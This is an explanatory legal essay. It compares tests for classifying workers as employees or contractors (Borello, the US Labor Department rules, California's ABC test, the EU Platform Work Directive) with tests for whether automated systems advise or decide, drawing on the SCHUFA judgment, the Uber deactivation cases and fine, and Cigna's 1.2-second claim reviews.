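| Investment | Separate factor, which compares the worker's investment with the firm's | Part of profit or loss, and the firm's investment is irrelevant |
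| Skill | Skill and initiative | Specialised skill or training that the firm doesn't provide |
| Permanence | One of six factors | Lesser factor |
| Place of the work in the business | Whether the work is critical, necessary or central to the business | Whether the work is a component of an integrated production process |

Under the 2026 rule, if both core factors point the same way, the other three are "highly unlikely" to outweigh them. This makes the test more predictable than Borello's list, but it still requires weighing factors.

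The two rules also differ on software that manages people. The 2024 rule treated supervision by technological means as evidence of control. One of the fourteen examples in the 2026 rule describes a delivery platform that monitors drivers' locations, varies its prices and deactivates accounts with too many cancellations. The department concludes that these practices don't indicate employment.

The UK Supreme Court counted Uber's warnings and log-offs as control, whatever the commercial reason for them. There is a reasonable case against this, because a business that hires an independent haulier may also track its goods, and it will stop using a haulier who keeps cancelling.

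According to El Cronista's *Employee or independent contractor?* (2026), the driver in the department's example can reject offers without consequences and work for competing apps, and the answer could change if the platform penalised rejections. So the department separates refusing an offer from cancelling a job the driver has accepted. This distinction works less well if an app hides the destination until after the driver accepts, as Uber's did, because cancelling is then the only way to turn down a trip because of its destination.

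Two other parts of the 2026 rule could still help a driver. The department added a caution that detailed instructions about how, when or where to work may indicate control even if the firm calls them safety or quality standards. And someone who can raise their earnings only by working longer or faster looks like an employee on the profit factor, which is close to what Lord Leggatt found about Uber's drivers. The control factor might therefore favor contractor status while the profit factor favors employee status, in which case the lesser factors would matter.

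The rule won't end the dispute, because it binds only the department's investigators. Dechert's *DOL Finalizes Independent Contractor Rule* (2026) warns employers that courts can still interpret the statute for themselves and that other laws use different tests.

### Presumption: Dynamex and the ABC test

Dynamex, a courier company, employed its California drivers until 2004, when it converted them all to contractors to save money. The drivers then had to supply their own vehicles and pay for fuel, tolls and insurance. They could generally choose their days, turn down deliveries, hire helpers and work for other couriers. Dynamex found the customers, set the prices it charged them and could drop a driver on three days' notice. Charles Lee, who had driven for the company for fifteen days, sued on behalf of drivers who worked only for Dynamex, arguing that their job was essentially the same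 as before the conversion.

In the Supreme Court of California's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018), the judges had to choose a test for the state's wage orders, which set minimum pay, maximum hours and basic conditions such as meal breaks. They adopted the ABC test. A worker is an employee unless the hiring firm proves all three of these conditions:

- **A.** The worker is "free from the control and direction of the hiring entity" in performing the work, both under the contract and in fact.
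- **B.** The worker "performs work that is outside the usual course of the hiring entity's business".
- **C.** The worker is "customarily engaged in an independently established trade, occupation, or business" that does the same kind of work as the firm is paying for.

If the firm fails to prove any one of these conditions, the worker is an employee and the court need not consider the others. Judges can take the conditions in any order, and the court suggested starting with B or C because they are often easier to decide than control. For example, a bakery that regularly uses a cake decorator for its custom cakes fails condition B, so the judge doesn't need to examine how closely the bakery supervises her.

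Condition A is the closest to the older tests. The court cited a Vermont case about people who knitted children's clothes at home, on their own machines and at hours they chose. The company supplied the yarn and patterns, and the Vermont judges found that this gave it enough control to fail the condition.

Condition B separates a plumber who mends a leak in a shop from a seamstress who sews dresses for a clothing manufacturer. In New Jersey's version, a firm can also satisfy B by showing that the work happens outside all of its places of business. California's court rejected that alternative because so many people now work from home.

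Condition C requires the worker to have an existing business, not just permission to start one. In a Virginia case, a firm that hired siding installers lost. The installers owned their tools, but the firm had no evidence that they had business cards, licences, premises or income from anyone else. A Connecticut court was more sympathetic to a firm whose car-repair appraisers had their own licences, home offices and business cards and had looked for other clients. It held that the lack of proof that they had found any could not alone decide the matter.

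The California court gave two main reasons for dropping Borello's approach in wage cases. Firms and workers can't easily predict the outcome of a test that weighs every circumstance, so they may not learn who is owed overtime until years later. A long list of factors also gives a firm many details to adjust, for instance by splitting its workforce into groups with slightly different conditions. The court also wanted to protect firms that pay the minimum wage from competitors that avoid it.

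Under Borello, the hiring firm already had to prove that its workers were contractors, so Dynamex did not shift the burden of proof. The larger change is that a strong fact can no longer make up for a weak one. A courier company could once have argued that its drivers' own vans and flexible hours outweighed the fact that delivery was its whole business, but under condition B nothing can outweigh that fact.

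The main objection to the test is that it can classify people as employees when they really do run a business but sell to a firm in the same trade. The court replied that a firm can give people flexible hours and still treat them as employees. It also feared that if willing workers could give up the protection, firms would prefer them and workers who kept it would lose their jobs.

Strictly speaking, the court decided only that the drivers could sue as a group. The test made a group suit easier because all of Dynamex's drivers delivered parcels for a delivery company, so a judge could decide condition B for everyone at once. California's legislature later extended the test well beyond wage orders through Section 2775 of the California Labor Code, although Proposition 22, a ballot measure, exempted many app-based drivers.

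Both sides are more confident about what the ABC test does to jobs than the evidence justifies. The best-known study is *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification* (2024), a Mercatus Center working paper by Palagashvili and three colleagues. They compared affected occupations in California with the same occupations elsewhere and found that self-employment fell by about 10% after the legislation, with no robust offsetting rise in ordinary employment. If the law had mainly turned mislabelled contractors into employees, ordinary employment should have risen. However, the law took effect in January 2020, weeks before the pandemic, whose effects on California and its service occupations are hard to separate from the law's. The paper also measures employment rather than misclassification, so it can't show how many false labels the test removed. Repeated random audits like Minnesota's, before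 and after a change in the test, would be better evidence.

### The European presumption

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, uses a milder presumption. It covers work organised through digital platforms with automated monitoring or decision-making systems. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the law presumes employment only once facts indicating direction and control by the platform are found. The platform then has to prove that the relationship is something else. How the work is actually done, including what the software does, counts for more than the contract.

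A worker in California doesn't need to show control to benefit from the ABC test, but a worker in Europe needs some evidence of control to benefit from the presumption of employment. A European platform can rebut that presumption under its country's ordinary definition of employment, without having to meet three fixed conditions as the ABC test requires.

What counts as direction and control will vary by country. The Commission originally proposed EU-wide criteria, but governments couldn't agree on them and left most of the detail to each state, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) describes, for instance, a Polish draft law that lets the labour inspectorate start a reclassification itself after an inspection. The presumption doesn't cover tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a state chooses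 to include them (Crowell & Moring, *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them*, 2025). For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

That was also the deadline for putting the directive into national law, and most states missed it. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report that cites a count by EUobserver, names only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as having met it. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had complied with parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. The Commission can take late states to the EU's Court of Justice, which can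 fine them. The directive therefore offers almost no evidence yet about how its presumption works in practice.

### One driver under each test

Suppose Dana drives a van for a parcel company. Her contract describes her as an independent contractor who may choose her days, refuse any job, work for rivals and send a helper. She owns the van and has worked for the company four days a week for three years. She spends a fifth day delivering for a florist and a bakery, both clients she found on her own. In December she pays her cousin to help. The company sets the fee per parcel, and its app offers fewer jobs to drivers who refuse too many, a practice the contract doesn't mention.

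| Test | Probable result for Dana | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract first (Australia, 2022) | Contractor | Her written rights to refuse work and send a helper |
| Borello's factors | Uncertain | Her van, helper and customers against her three years in the company's main business |
| Federal rule of 2024 | Uncertain, closer to employee | Delivery is central to the business, and the app supervises her |
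| Federal rule of 2026 | Probably contractor | She can work for others and profit from her van and helper |
| ABC test (California) | Employee | Parcel delivery is the company's usual business |
| EU directive | Depends on the country | Whether the penalty for refusing jobs triggers the presumption, and whether the company can rebut it |

The app's penalty would probably never come up under the contract-first approach, because it isn't in the contract. It would matter under section 15AA, and it would count towards control under either federal rule. Under the ABC test it is irrelevant because Dana is an employee before the judge gets to condition A. In New Jersey, though, the company could argue that Dana works on the road and so outside its places of business. A judge who accepted this would have to go on to the other two conditions.

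If Dana repaired the company's computers on the same terms, the company could satisfy condition B, and her other customers would help it satisfy condition C. The refusal penalty could then decide the case. So the ABC test is very predictable when the work is plainly the firm's own trade, but much less so otherwise.

Whether California's answer for Dana is a mistake depends on the purpose of the rule. The fixed fee per parcel is a good reason to include her if a minimum wage law exists to protect people who can't negotiate their pay, but her florist and bakery are a good reason to leave her out if the law should exclude anyone who runs a real business.

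### What moving the burden costs

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose inspectors review 1,000 people whom platforms treat as contractors, and 200 of them are really employees. That share matches the European Commission's estimate that about one in five platform workers is misclassified. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| What the evidence looks like | Real employees | Real contractors |
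|---|---|---|
| Clearly an employee | 120 | 20 |
| Unclear | 70 | 160 |
| Clearly a contractor | 10 | 620 |

If the worker has the burden of proof, every unclear case is decided in the firm's favor. The inspectors miss 80 real employees (70 + 10) and wrongly classify 20 contractors as employees. If the firm has the burden, every unclear case is decided in the worker's favor. The inspectors then miss only 10 employees, but they wrongly classify 180 contractors as employees (160 + 20).

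Moving the burden therefore protects 70 more employees but wrongly classifies 160 more contractors as employees, so total mistakes rise from 100 to 190. The move is still worthwhile if missing an employee does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as misclassifying a contractor (160 ÷ 70). That seems plausible when the missed employee goes without the minimum wage and the contractor only has to be paid through payroll, but less so if firms respond by dropping the contractor.

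The result also depends heavily on the share of real employees in the group. Suppose half of the 1,000 were really employees, and the evidence were unclear for the same proportions of employees and contractors as before. Moving the burden would then protect 175 more employees and wrongly classify 100 more contractors as employees, reducing total mistakes. This supports the European trigger, because requiring some evidence of control first should mean that the directive's presumption applies to a group with a higher share of real employees. But employees who can't find that evidence get no help from the presumption.

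Requiring a firm to prove several conditions increases the number of real contractors who are classified as employees. If a firm had a 90% chance of proving each ABC condition for a real contractor, and the three chances were independent, it would prove all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The conditions overlap in practice, so the firm would probably lose less often than this, but it can still lose more often than its good evidence on each condition would suggest.

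These calculations hold the evidence fixed, which understates the benefit of a presumption. The firm usually has the dispatch records, messages and app settings, but it has little reason to produce or even keep them if it wins unclear cases. Under a presumption that makes the firm lose those cases, an honest firm will keep good records, and some of the 160 unclear contractors would become clear ones.

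The same reasoning applies to the bank and its loan officer. The bank can find out how long she spends on each application, how often she departs from the credit score and what happens to her when she does. A rejected applicant can find out almost none of this. If applicants had to prove that the score determined the decision, the bank would win most unclear cases, whatever the truth was. This is the main reason to consider an ABC-style test for advisory systems. A bank that gave its officer the full file and enough time could meet the burden of proof under that test fairly easily.

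## Where the law already asks whether a system advises or decides

European law has had a test for cases like the loan officer's since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, began to apply. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of online credit applications and recruitment without any human intervention.

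An operator may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the operator must explain the logic behind the decision and provide safeguards, including a chance to have a human intervene and to contest the result. These rules apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

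In the two main disputes about that word, a credit agency said its customers made the decisions, and Uber said its own staff did.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In July 2018 a woman applied for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a lending service run by the German bank TeamBank. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96% for her. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, TeamBank considered this a "significantly increased to high risk" and turned her down, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment.

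She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. The agency described its methods in broad terms but kept the weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. If so, Article 22 didn't apply to SCHUFA. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse refused to order SCHUFA to tell her more, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the article.

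In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union divided Article 22 of the GDPR into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. The scores easily met the second condition because SCHUFA calculated them automatically.

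For the third condition, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score plays a determining role. The court concluded that SCHUFA itself made a decision about the applicant when it produced the score.

The judges then checked this reading against the purpose of the article. They saw a risk of circumvention if the score were treated as only a preparatory step and only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then escape the restrictions on automated decisions even though its scores largely determined who got a loan. The applicant would also struggle to get an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

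This is close to Lord Leggatt's reasoning about Uber's contracts. The European judges wouldn't let the division of work between an agency and a bank determine whether Article 22 applied.

The judgment matters for advisory systems because the court applied the words "solely automated" to the calculation of the score rather than to the bank's refusal. It therefore didn't have to investigate what the bank's staff did with each application. A loan officer could have signed every refusal, and the score would still have been a solely automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily enough.

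It is less clear how the judgment applies to a bank that builds its own scoring model. The argument about the effect on the applicant applies equally, but the argument about circumvention depends partly on the involvement of three parties, and a bank that built the model can explain how it works.

The Wiesbaden finding also concerned only low scores. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants and its system recommends refusing 200 of them because of low scores. The loan officer refuses all 200, along with 80 of the 800 applicants the system recommends approving. None of the 200 low scorers gets a loan, so the score settles the outcome for them. Yet the officer's override rate, the share of cases in which she departs from the recommendation, is 8%, which might suggest real independence.

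### The objection that SCHUFA decides nothing

SCHUFA lends no money and has no contract with the people it scores. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a commentary that welcomes the judgment, accepts that strictly speaking the agency doesn't take decisions about anyone. It also points out that under the court's test, the same score would be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a cutoff, but not at a bank that treats the score as one factor among several. This is awkward because the agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a future customer will use the score.

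The commentary suggests treating every credit score as a decision. It compares this with American law, which requires credit agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, however the scores are later used. Treating every score as a decision would make SCHUFA's duties predictable, but it would also restrict scores that hardly affect anyone.

The same score getting two classifications isn't a serious problem in itself. A driver can be a worker for one firm and an independent contractor for another, because the answer depends on how each firm treats her. The objection is stronger when it comes to knowledge, since Uber knew how it treated its drivers, whereas a credit agency may have little idea what happens to a score after selling it. SCHUFA wasn't quite in that position in the woman's case, because it had supplied TeamBank with a scoring model that was made specially for EasyCredit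 and drew on the bank's own record of defaults.

OLG Bamberg, an appeal court in Bavaria, took the objection further in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026). It took the view that producing or passing on a score isn't enough to bring a claim under Article 22, and that the automated decision must take legal effect directly, without a third party stepping in on its own responsibility. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment if a bank counts as stepping in just by signing the refusal. It fits better if the bank must form its own view, but then the court still needs evidence of how the bank used the score.

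### Who has to prove that the score was decisive

The EU judges accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks relied heavily on the scores, and left national courts to determine whether the same was true in other cases. German courts then disagreed about how much proof a claimant needs. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes the split.

Some trial courts required little proof that a score had determined a decision. In 2024 a court in Leipzig found it enough that a score might, in the abstract, determine someone's decision. In 2025 a court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's scores had a determining influence, because businesses pay for them and the agency is central to the credit market. SCHUFA could rebut the presumption but failed to, and the claimant, who had evidence of specific loan refusals, won €3,000 for several violations.

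Appeal courts in Nuremberg and Munich rejected any general presumption that lenders rely mainly on the score. As OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025) explains, a claimant had to show that a particular lender had done so in their own case. One reason the courts gave was that German lending rules require banks to consider income, collateral and other assets as well. This isn't strong evidence, because a rule about what lenders should consider doesn't show what they actually do.

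The woman's case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled in late 2025. TeamBank had confirmed that it requested a SCHUFA score for every application and used it at several stages of its assessment, but argued that the score was only one factor alongside income and existing debts. As PPC Land reports, the court found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient even if other factors also affected the result. It gave weight to TeamBank's special model for this loan product, since a bank would have little reason to commission one and then ignore it. The court ordered the Hessian commissioner to make SCHUFA explain the woman's score.

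Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled on the burden of proof on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores, and an appeal court in Dresden had ruled for them without establishing whether the scores had harmed them. According to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), the Bundesgerichtshof sent the cases back because European law requires a significant disadvantage. But it made that disadvantage much easier to prove, because a claimant only has to show that a contract fell through around the time SCHUFA supplied the score. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains that this creates a factual presumption that the score was decisive.

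This arrangement resembles the presumption in the EU's Platform Work Directive, where a worker first needs some evidence of control, but Germany requires weaker evidence. If a bank requests a score for every application, every refusal comes shortly after a score, even when the applicant had an excellent score and was refused for having no income. The German presumption will therefore sometimes be wrong, but it is still reasonable because applicants usually can't find out why the bank refused them.

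The presumption works against SCHUFA, but the bank holds most of the evidence, so SCHUFA might need the bank's records to show that something else explained the refusal. PayTechLaw advises lenders that don't want the score to play a determining role to document how much weight they gave it and what else they considered, possibly including a person's involvement. But a ticked box marked "other factors considered" would prove very little.

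Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has also required an actual decision. In VwGH (2026), it confirmed that the possibility of harm alone doesn't entitle someone to an explanation, and it criticised a lower court for making no findings about a specific decision or its effects. Whether there was a decision should matter less for explanations of SCHUFA scores under a new German law. Reuters reported that the law would take effect on 20 November 2026 and oblige SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not anyone had lost a contract because of the score.

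### Human review at Uber

SCHUFA argued that somebody else made the decision, while Uber argued in a Dutch case that its own staff had made it. Uber had told drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, and they lost their income from the app. Nobody at Uber had met them or heard their side. The drivers asked for the personal data behind the decisions, and part of the dispute was whether software alone had made the decisions.

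Uber replied that after each fraud signal, one or more members of its Risk team in Kraków had investigated the case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown this work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court found no examples or figures of the team contacting a driver after the first warning and temporary block, then using the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent. It ordered Uber to give the drivers access to the data so they could check whether it was accurate and lawful.

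(The last paragraph of that summary states the opposite, that every case involved meaningful human intervention. This was the lower court's view in 2021 and doesn't fit the appeal court's reasoning.)

The ruling rested on missing evidence, so the people in Kraków may still have examined every file carefully. But Uber was in the best position to prove that they had, and a few case histories in which an investigator had cleared a driver would have helped. The court in effect held the lack of evidence against Uber, even though the drivers had brought the case.

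The Uber judges also had to decide whether human reviewers contributed anything, a question the SCHUFA judgment left open. In SCHUFA, the court could treat the score as the decision without examining what the bank's staff did. Uber, however, ran both the fraud detection and the human review. Most operators that use their own advisory system are in the same position.

### The fine of August 2026

Three years later the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which supervises Uber's data protection across the EU, fined the company €824,990,000. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022 and deactivated accounts for suspected fraud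 or ratings that were too low. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these automatic decisions.

The fine is much larger than anything at stake in the Amsterdam case, but it is less useful as a guide to human review. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) that the finding rested on the "complete absence of human intervention". The regulator therefore didn't need to decide how much review would have been enough. An operator that has a person click "confirm" after two seconds can still argue that the fine is irrelevant to its system, but the Amsterdam ruling directly threatens that system.

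The two cases also cover different decisions. CNIL lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. It doesn't list permanent deactivations for fraud, which Uber's team in Kraków was supposed to have reviewed.

Uber disputes the finding. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports the company's position that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. Uber also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations for low ratings. DutchNews.nl (2026), however, reports that Uber "no longer" did this, which suggests that it once did. Vimal (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*, quotes the company as saying that the regulator had examined "historic policies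 that were discontinued years ago".

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, which would make the fine about €6.5 million per driver. But that count covers only one of at least four years, and it excludes drivers whom the software temporarily suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

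Uber said it would appeal when the fine became public, and PPC Land and Vimal both report that it has since done so. No outcome is known, and the company is still contesting two earlier Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024. European courts often reduce or annul large data protection fines, so it would be unwise to treat this one as settled law.

The Dutch authority has also addressed how much review is enough. In a draft published for consultation in March 2025, it argued that reviewers need genuine authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case calls for it. This is stricter than requiring only the power to depart from a recommendation. A loan officer with full authority who approves an obviously wrong refusal would not have meaningfully reviewed that case.

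### Statutory definitions

Lawmakers elsewhere have tried to write the distinction between advising and deciding into the statute itself. The table compares their definitions with Article 22.

| Rule | What brings a system within the rule | Who has to show it | Practice or design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | A decision without meaningful human involvement, or a score on which someone else draws strongly | The affected person in a lawsuit, with the help of a presumption in Germany; the operator must be able to show a regulator that it complies | Practice |
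| UK, Article 22A | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | The operator must be able to show a regulator that it complies | Practice, including how far the decision rests on profiling |
| California's privacy regulations | A significant decision without a human who meets three conditions | The state, if it brings a case | Practice, together with the reviewer's knowledge and authority |
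| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Use in a listed high-risk area, unless an exemption applies | The provider assesses its own system and documents the result | Mostly design and stated purpose |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | AI output that helps to make an important decision and could change the result | The state attorney general | What the output could do, and its use as a basis for the decision |

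**United Kingdom.** Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (using software to evaluate someone's characteristics). So if a bank refuses almost everyone with a low credit score, that counts against the claim that its loan officer was meaningfully involved.

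The statute doesn't define "meaningful". Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026. Guidance shows operators how the regulator is likely to treat them, but it doesn't bind a court.

Britain also relaxed the restriction itself. An operator no longer needs one of the three grounds in Article 22 for most solely automated decisions, although stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. An operator therefore gains less from falsely labelling a system as advisory than it did under the old rule, because the label now mostly lets it avoid these safeguards.

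**California.** The state's privacy regulations have the most detailed definition of what the reviewer must do. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. A business avoids this classification if a human is involved, and the human must:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision
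- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

All three conditions must hold, as in the ABC test for workers, but the regulations contain no presumption that they are unmet. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people beforehand, explain the technology's role on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

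The second condition is the most demanding. A recruiter who sees only a ranking of candidates doesn't satisfy it if their unopened applications contain relevant information. The loan officer with no access to bank statements would fail for the same reason, although California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that lenders hold because a separate federal statute covers it. The third condition is easier to satisfy on paper. A business can give its recruiter written authority to reject the ranking but expect her to process 200 candidates in a morning, which leaves little time to review their applications, so the regulator would need to consider the second and third conditions together.

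An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example because its output was a key factor. The agency dropped this in 2025. Under the final wording, a company can let software strongly influence its hiring without being covered, as long as a qualified person examines the output and the other evidence. That is defensible if the rule aims to keep a person in charge, but it does little to protect candidates from errors in the software, because a bad ranking can still mislead a conscientious recruiter.

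The **EU AI Act** classifies AI systems for hiring, credit assessment and several other purposes as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system from this category if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions, or prepare for an assessment, such as by translating or indexing application documents.

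The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so any such system in one of the listed areas is always high-risk. Scoring an individual's credit is profiling, so a company can't get a credit-scoring system exempted by describing it as preparation for a loan officer's decision. The same is true of most software that ranks job applicants. Calling these systems advisory therefore makes little difference under the Act.

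Where the exemption is available, it depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do. The Act defines that intention by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Because the provider writes these documents, this test has the same weakness as the Australian High Court's contract-first method. A provider could describe its software as sorting complaints for human assessment while its customers reject the lowest-ranked ones without assessing them.

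The Act contains some protection against this. The provider has to document why it considers the system exempt, and regulators can ask for the document and overrule the provider's conclusion. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules. A customer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's legal duties. The European Commission's guidelines are supposed to add practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, which would be particularly useful for "preparatory" tasks.

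Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered any system that made an important decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. The definition set a lower threshold than the term suggests. A factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The law expressly included recommendations used as a basis for the decision.

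This wording makes an advisory label nearly useless, since any useful advice can alter an outcome. It also removes the need to establish what the reviewer did, which is difficult. The drawback is that the rule also covers operators whose staff decide everything carefully and use AI as one source among many. Business groups objected to the law's breadth and cost. An attempt to narrow it failed in 2025, and the legislature then postponed its start from February to June 2026.

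These definitions can lead to different results for the same workplace. Suppose a university uses software to recommend which applicants to admit. An experienced admissions officer spends half an hour on each application, reads everything and rejects a fifth of the recommendations. Colorado's 2024 wording would cover the software because its recommendation could change the result. The officer's work would count as human involvement under California's regulations, and probably as meaningful involvement under the British test. In the EU, Article 22 probably wouldn't restrict the decision, but the AI Act would still treat the software as high-risk if it profiled the applicants. If the university then gave the officer two minutes per application and showed her only the recommendation, the results would probably change in California, in Britain and under Article 22, but would stay the same under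 the AI Act and Colorado's wording.

### Whether Article 22 will survive

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to PPC Land's report on the Uber fine, the proposal would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an operator may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. In August 2026 this was still a proposal, and the existing Article 22 remained in force.

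The change would affect the ground for decisions that are necessary for a contract. At present, a rejected loan applicant can argue that the bank didn't need to automate the decision because its staff could have made it. Under the proposal, this argument would fail. The bank would still have to explain the decision and offer human intervention afterwards, but it would have less to gain by pretending that a loan officer had made the decision. Weakening the restriction would therefore probably reduce false advisory labels, but also allow more decisions to take effect before any person has considered them.

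## Gathering the evidence: does the reviewer really decide?

Most of the legal definitions of human involvement depend on what the reviewer does with each case, and an operator's written policy can't prove what she does. Inspectors and courts need evidence of the reviewer's working conditions, to show whether she could depart from the system's output, and of her decisions, to show whether she does so when the output is wrong.

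The findings about control in Uber v Aslam are a useful guide to a reviewer's working conditions, because an operator can restrict a reviewer in much the same ways that Uber restricted its drivers.

| What Uber did | Question about the reviewer | An answer that suggests the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hid the destination until pick-up | What information does the operator withhold from her? | She sees the score but not the evidence behind it |
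| Gave drivers ten seconds to accept a ride | How much time does she have for each case? | Less time than it takes to read the file |
| Warned drivers who refused too many rides and logged them off | What happens to reviewers who depart from the output? | They need a manager's consent, or their departures count against them |
| Set the fares and wrote the terms | Who sets the options? | She can accept or reject, but can't ask for more documents or offer a smaller loan |
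| Used ratings to manage and remove drivers | How does the operator score her performance? | By her speed, or by how often she agrees with the system |
| Limited contact with passengers | Can she contact the person affected? | She never hears the applicant's side |

Employers also control their staff in many ways that don't affect who decides. A bank can fix the loan officer's hours and make her follow its lending policy without taking the decision away from her. The conditions in the table matter if they stop her from forming her own view of an application, or make it difficult or risky for her to act on it.

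It helps to compare the effort the reviewer needs to agree with the score and to disagree with it. If the bank requires written reasons for every decision, the requirement doesn't push her either way. If it requires them only when she departs from the score, agreeing is easier, especially when it's four o'clock and she has 30 applications left.

Very bad review conditions can come close to proving that the officer doesn't decide, but good conditions don't prove that she does, since an officer with the full file and half an hour per case may still copy the recommendation.

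### Review times: 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The best-known figure for review time comes from Cigna, a large American health insurer. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. For some common tests, Cigna uses software called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to check whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of conditions that justify the test. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

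The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, found from internal Cigna records that the company's doctors had used this method to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's doctors had time to study very few claims properly, even if the average hides differences between claims and they signed most of them at once. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent all 100 hours on five-minute reviews and no time on the other claims, they would have reviewed 1,200 claims, or 0.4%.

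The doctors' other working conditions suggest the same conclusion. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches, and one doctor described clearing 50 in about ten seconds. Each month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

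Cigna rejects this account as "riddled with factual errors". It says PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after the patient has had them. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and the company says medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. Cigna's published reply gives no figure of its own for how long those reviews take.

The 94% figure helps show how often patients lose money, but not who made the denials, because the doctors were involved only in the remaining claims. Cigna has a better argument, which is that a denial can be correct even if the doctor barely looked at the claim, as long as the list of diagnoses is medically sound. Testing this would require knowing how often the doctors approved claims that the software had flagged and how often the flags were wrong, but neither Cigna nor its critics have published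 those numbers.

Cigna (2025) also denied in a court filing that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one makes little difference to who decides, since a simple list of codes can settle a claim as completely as a machine-learning model can.

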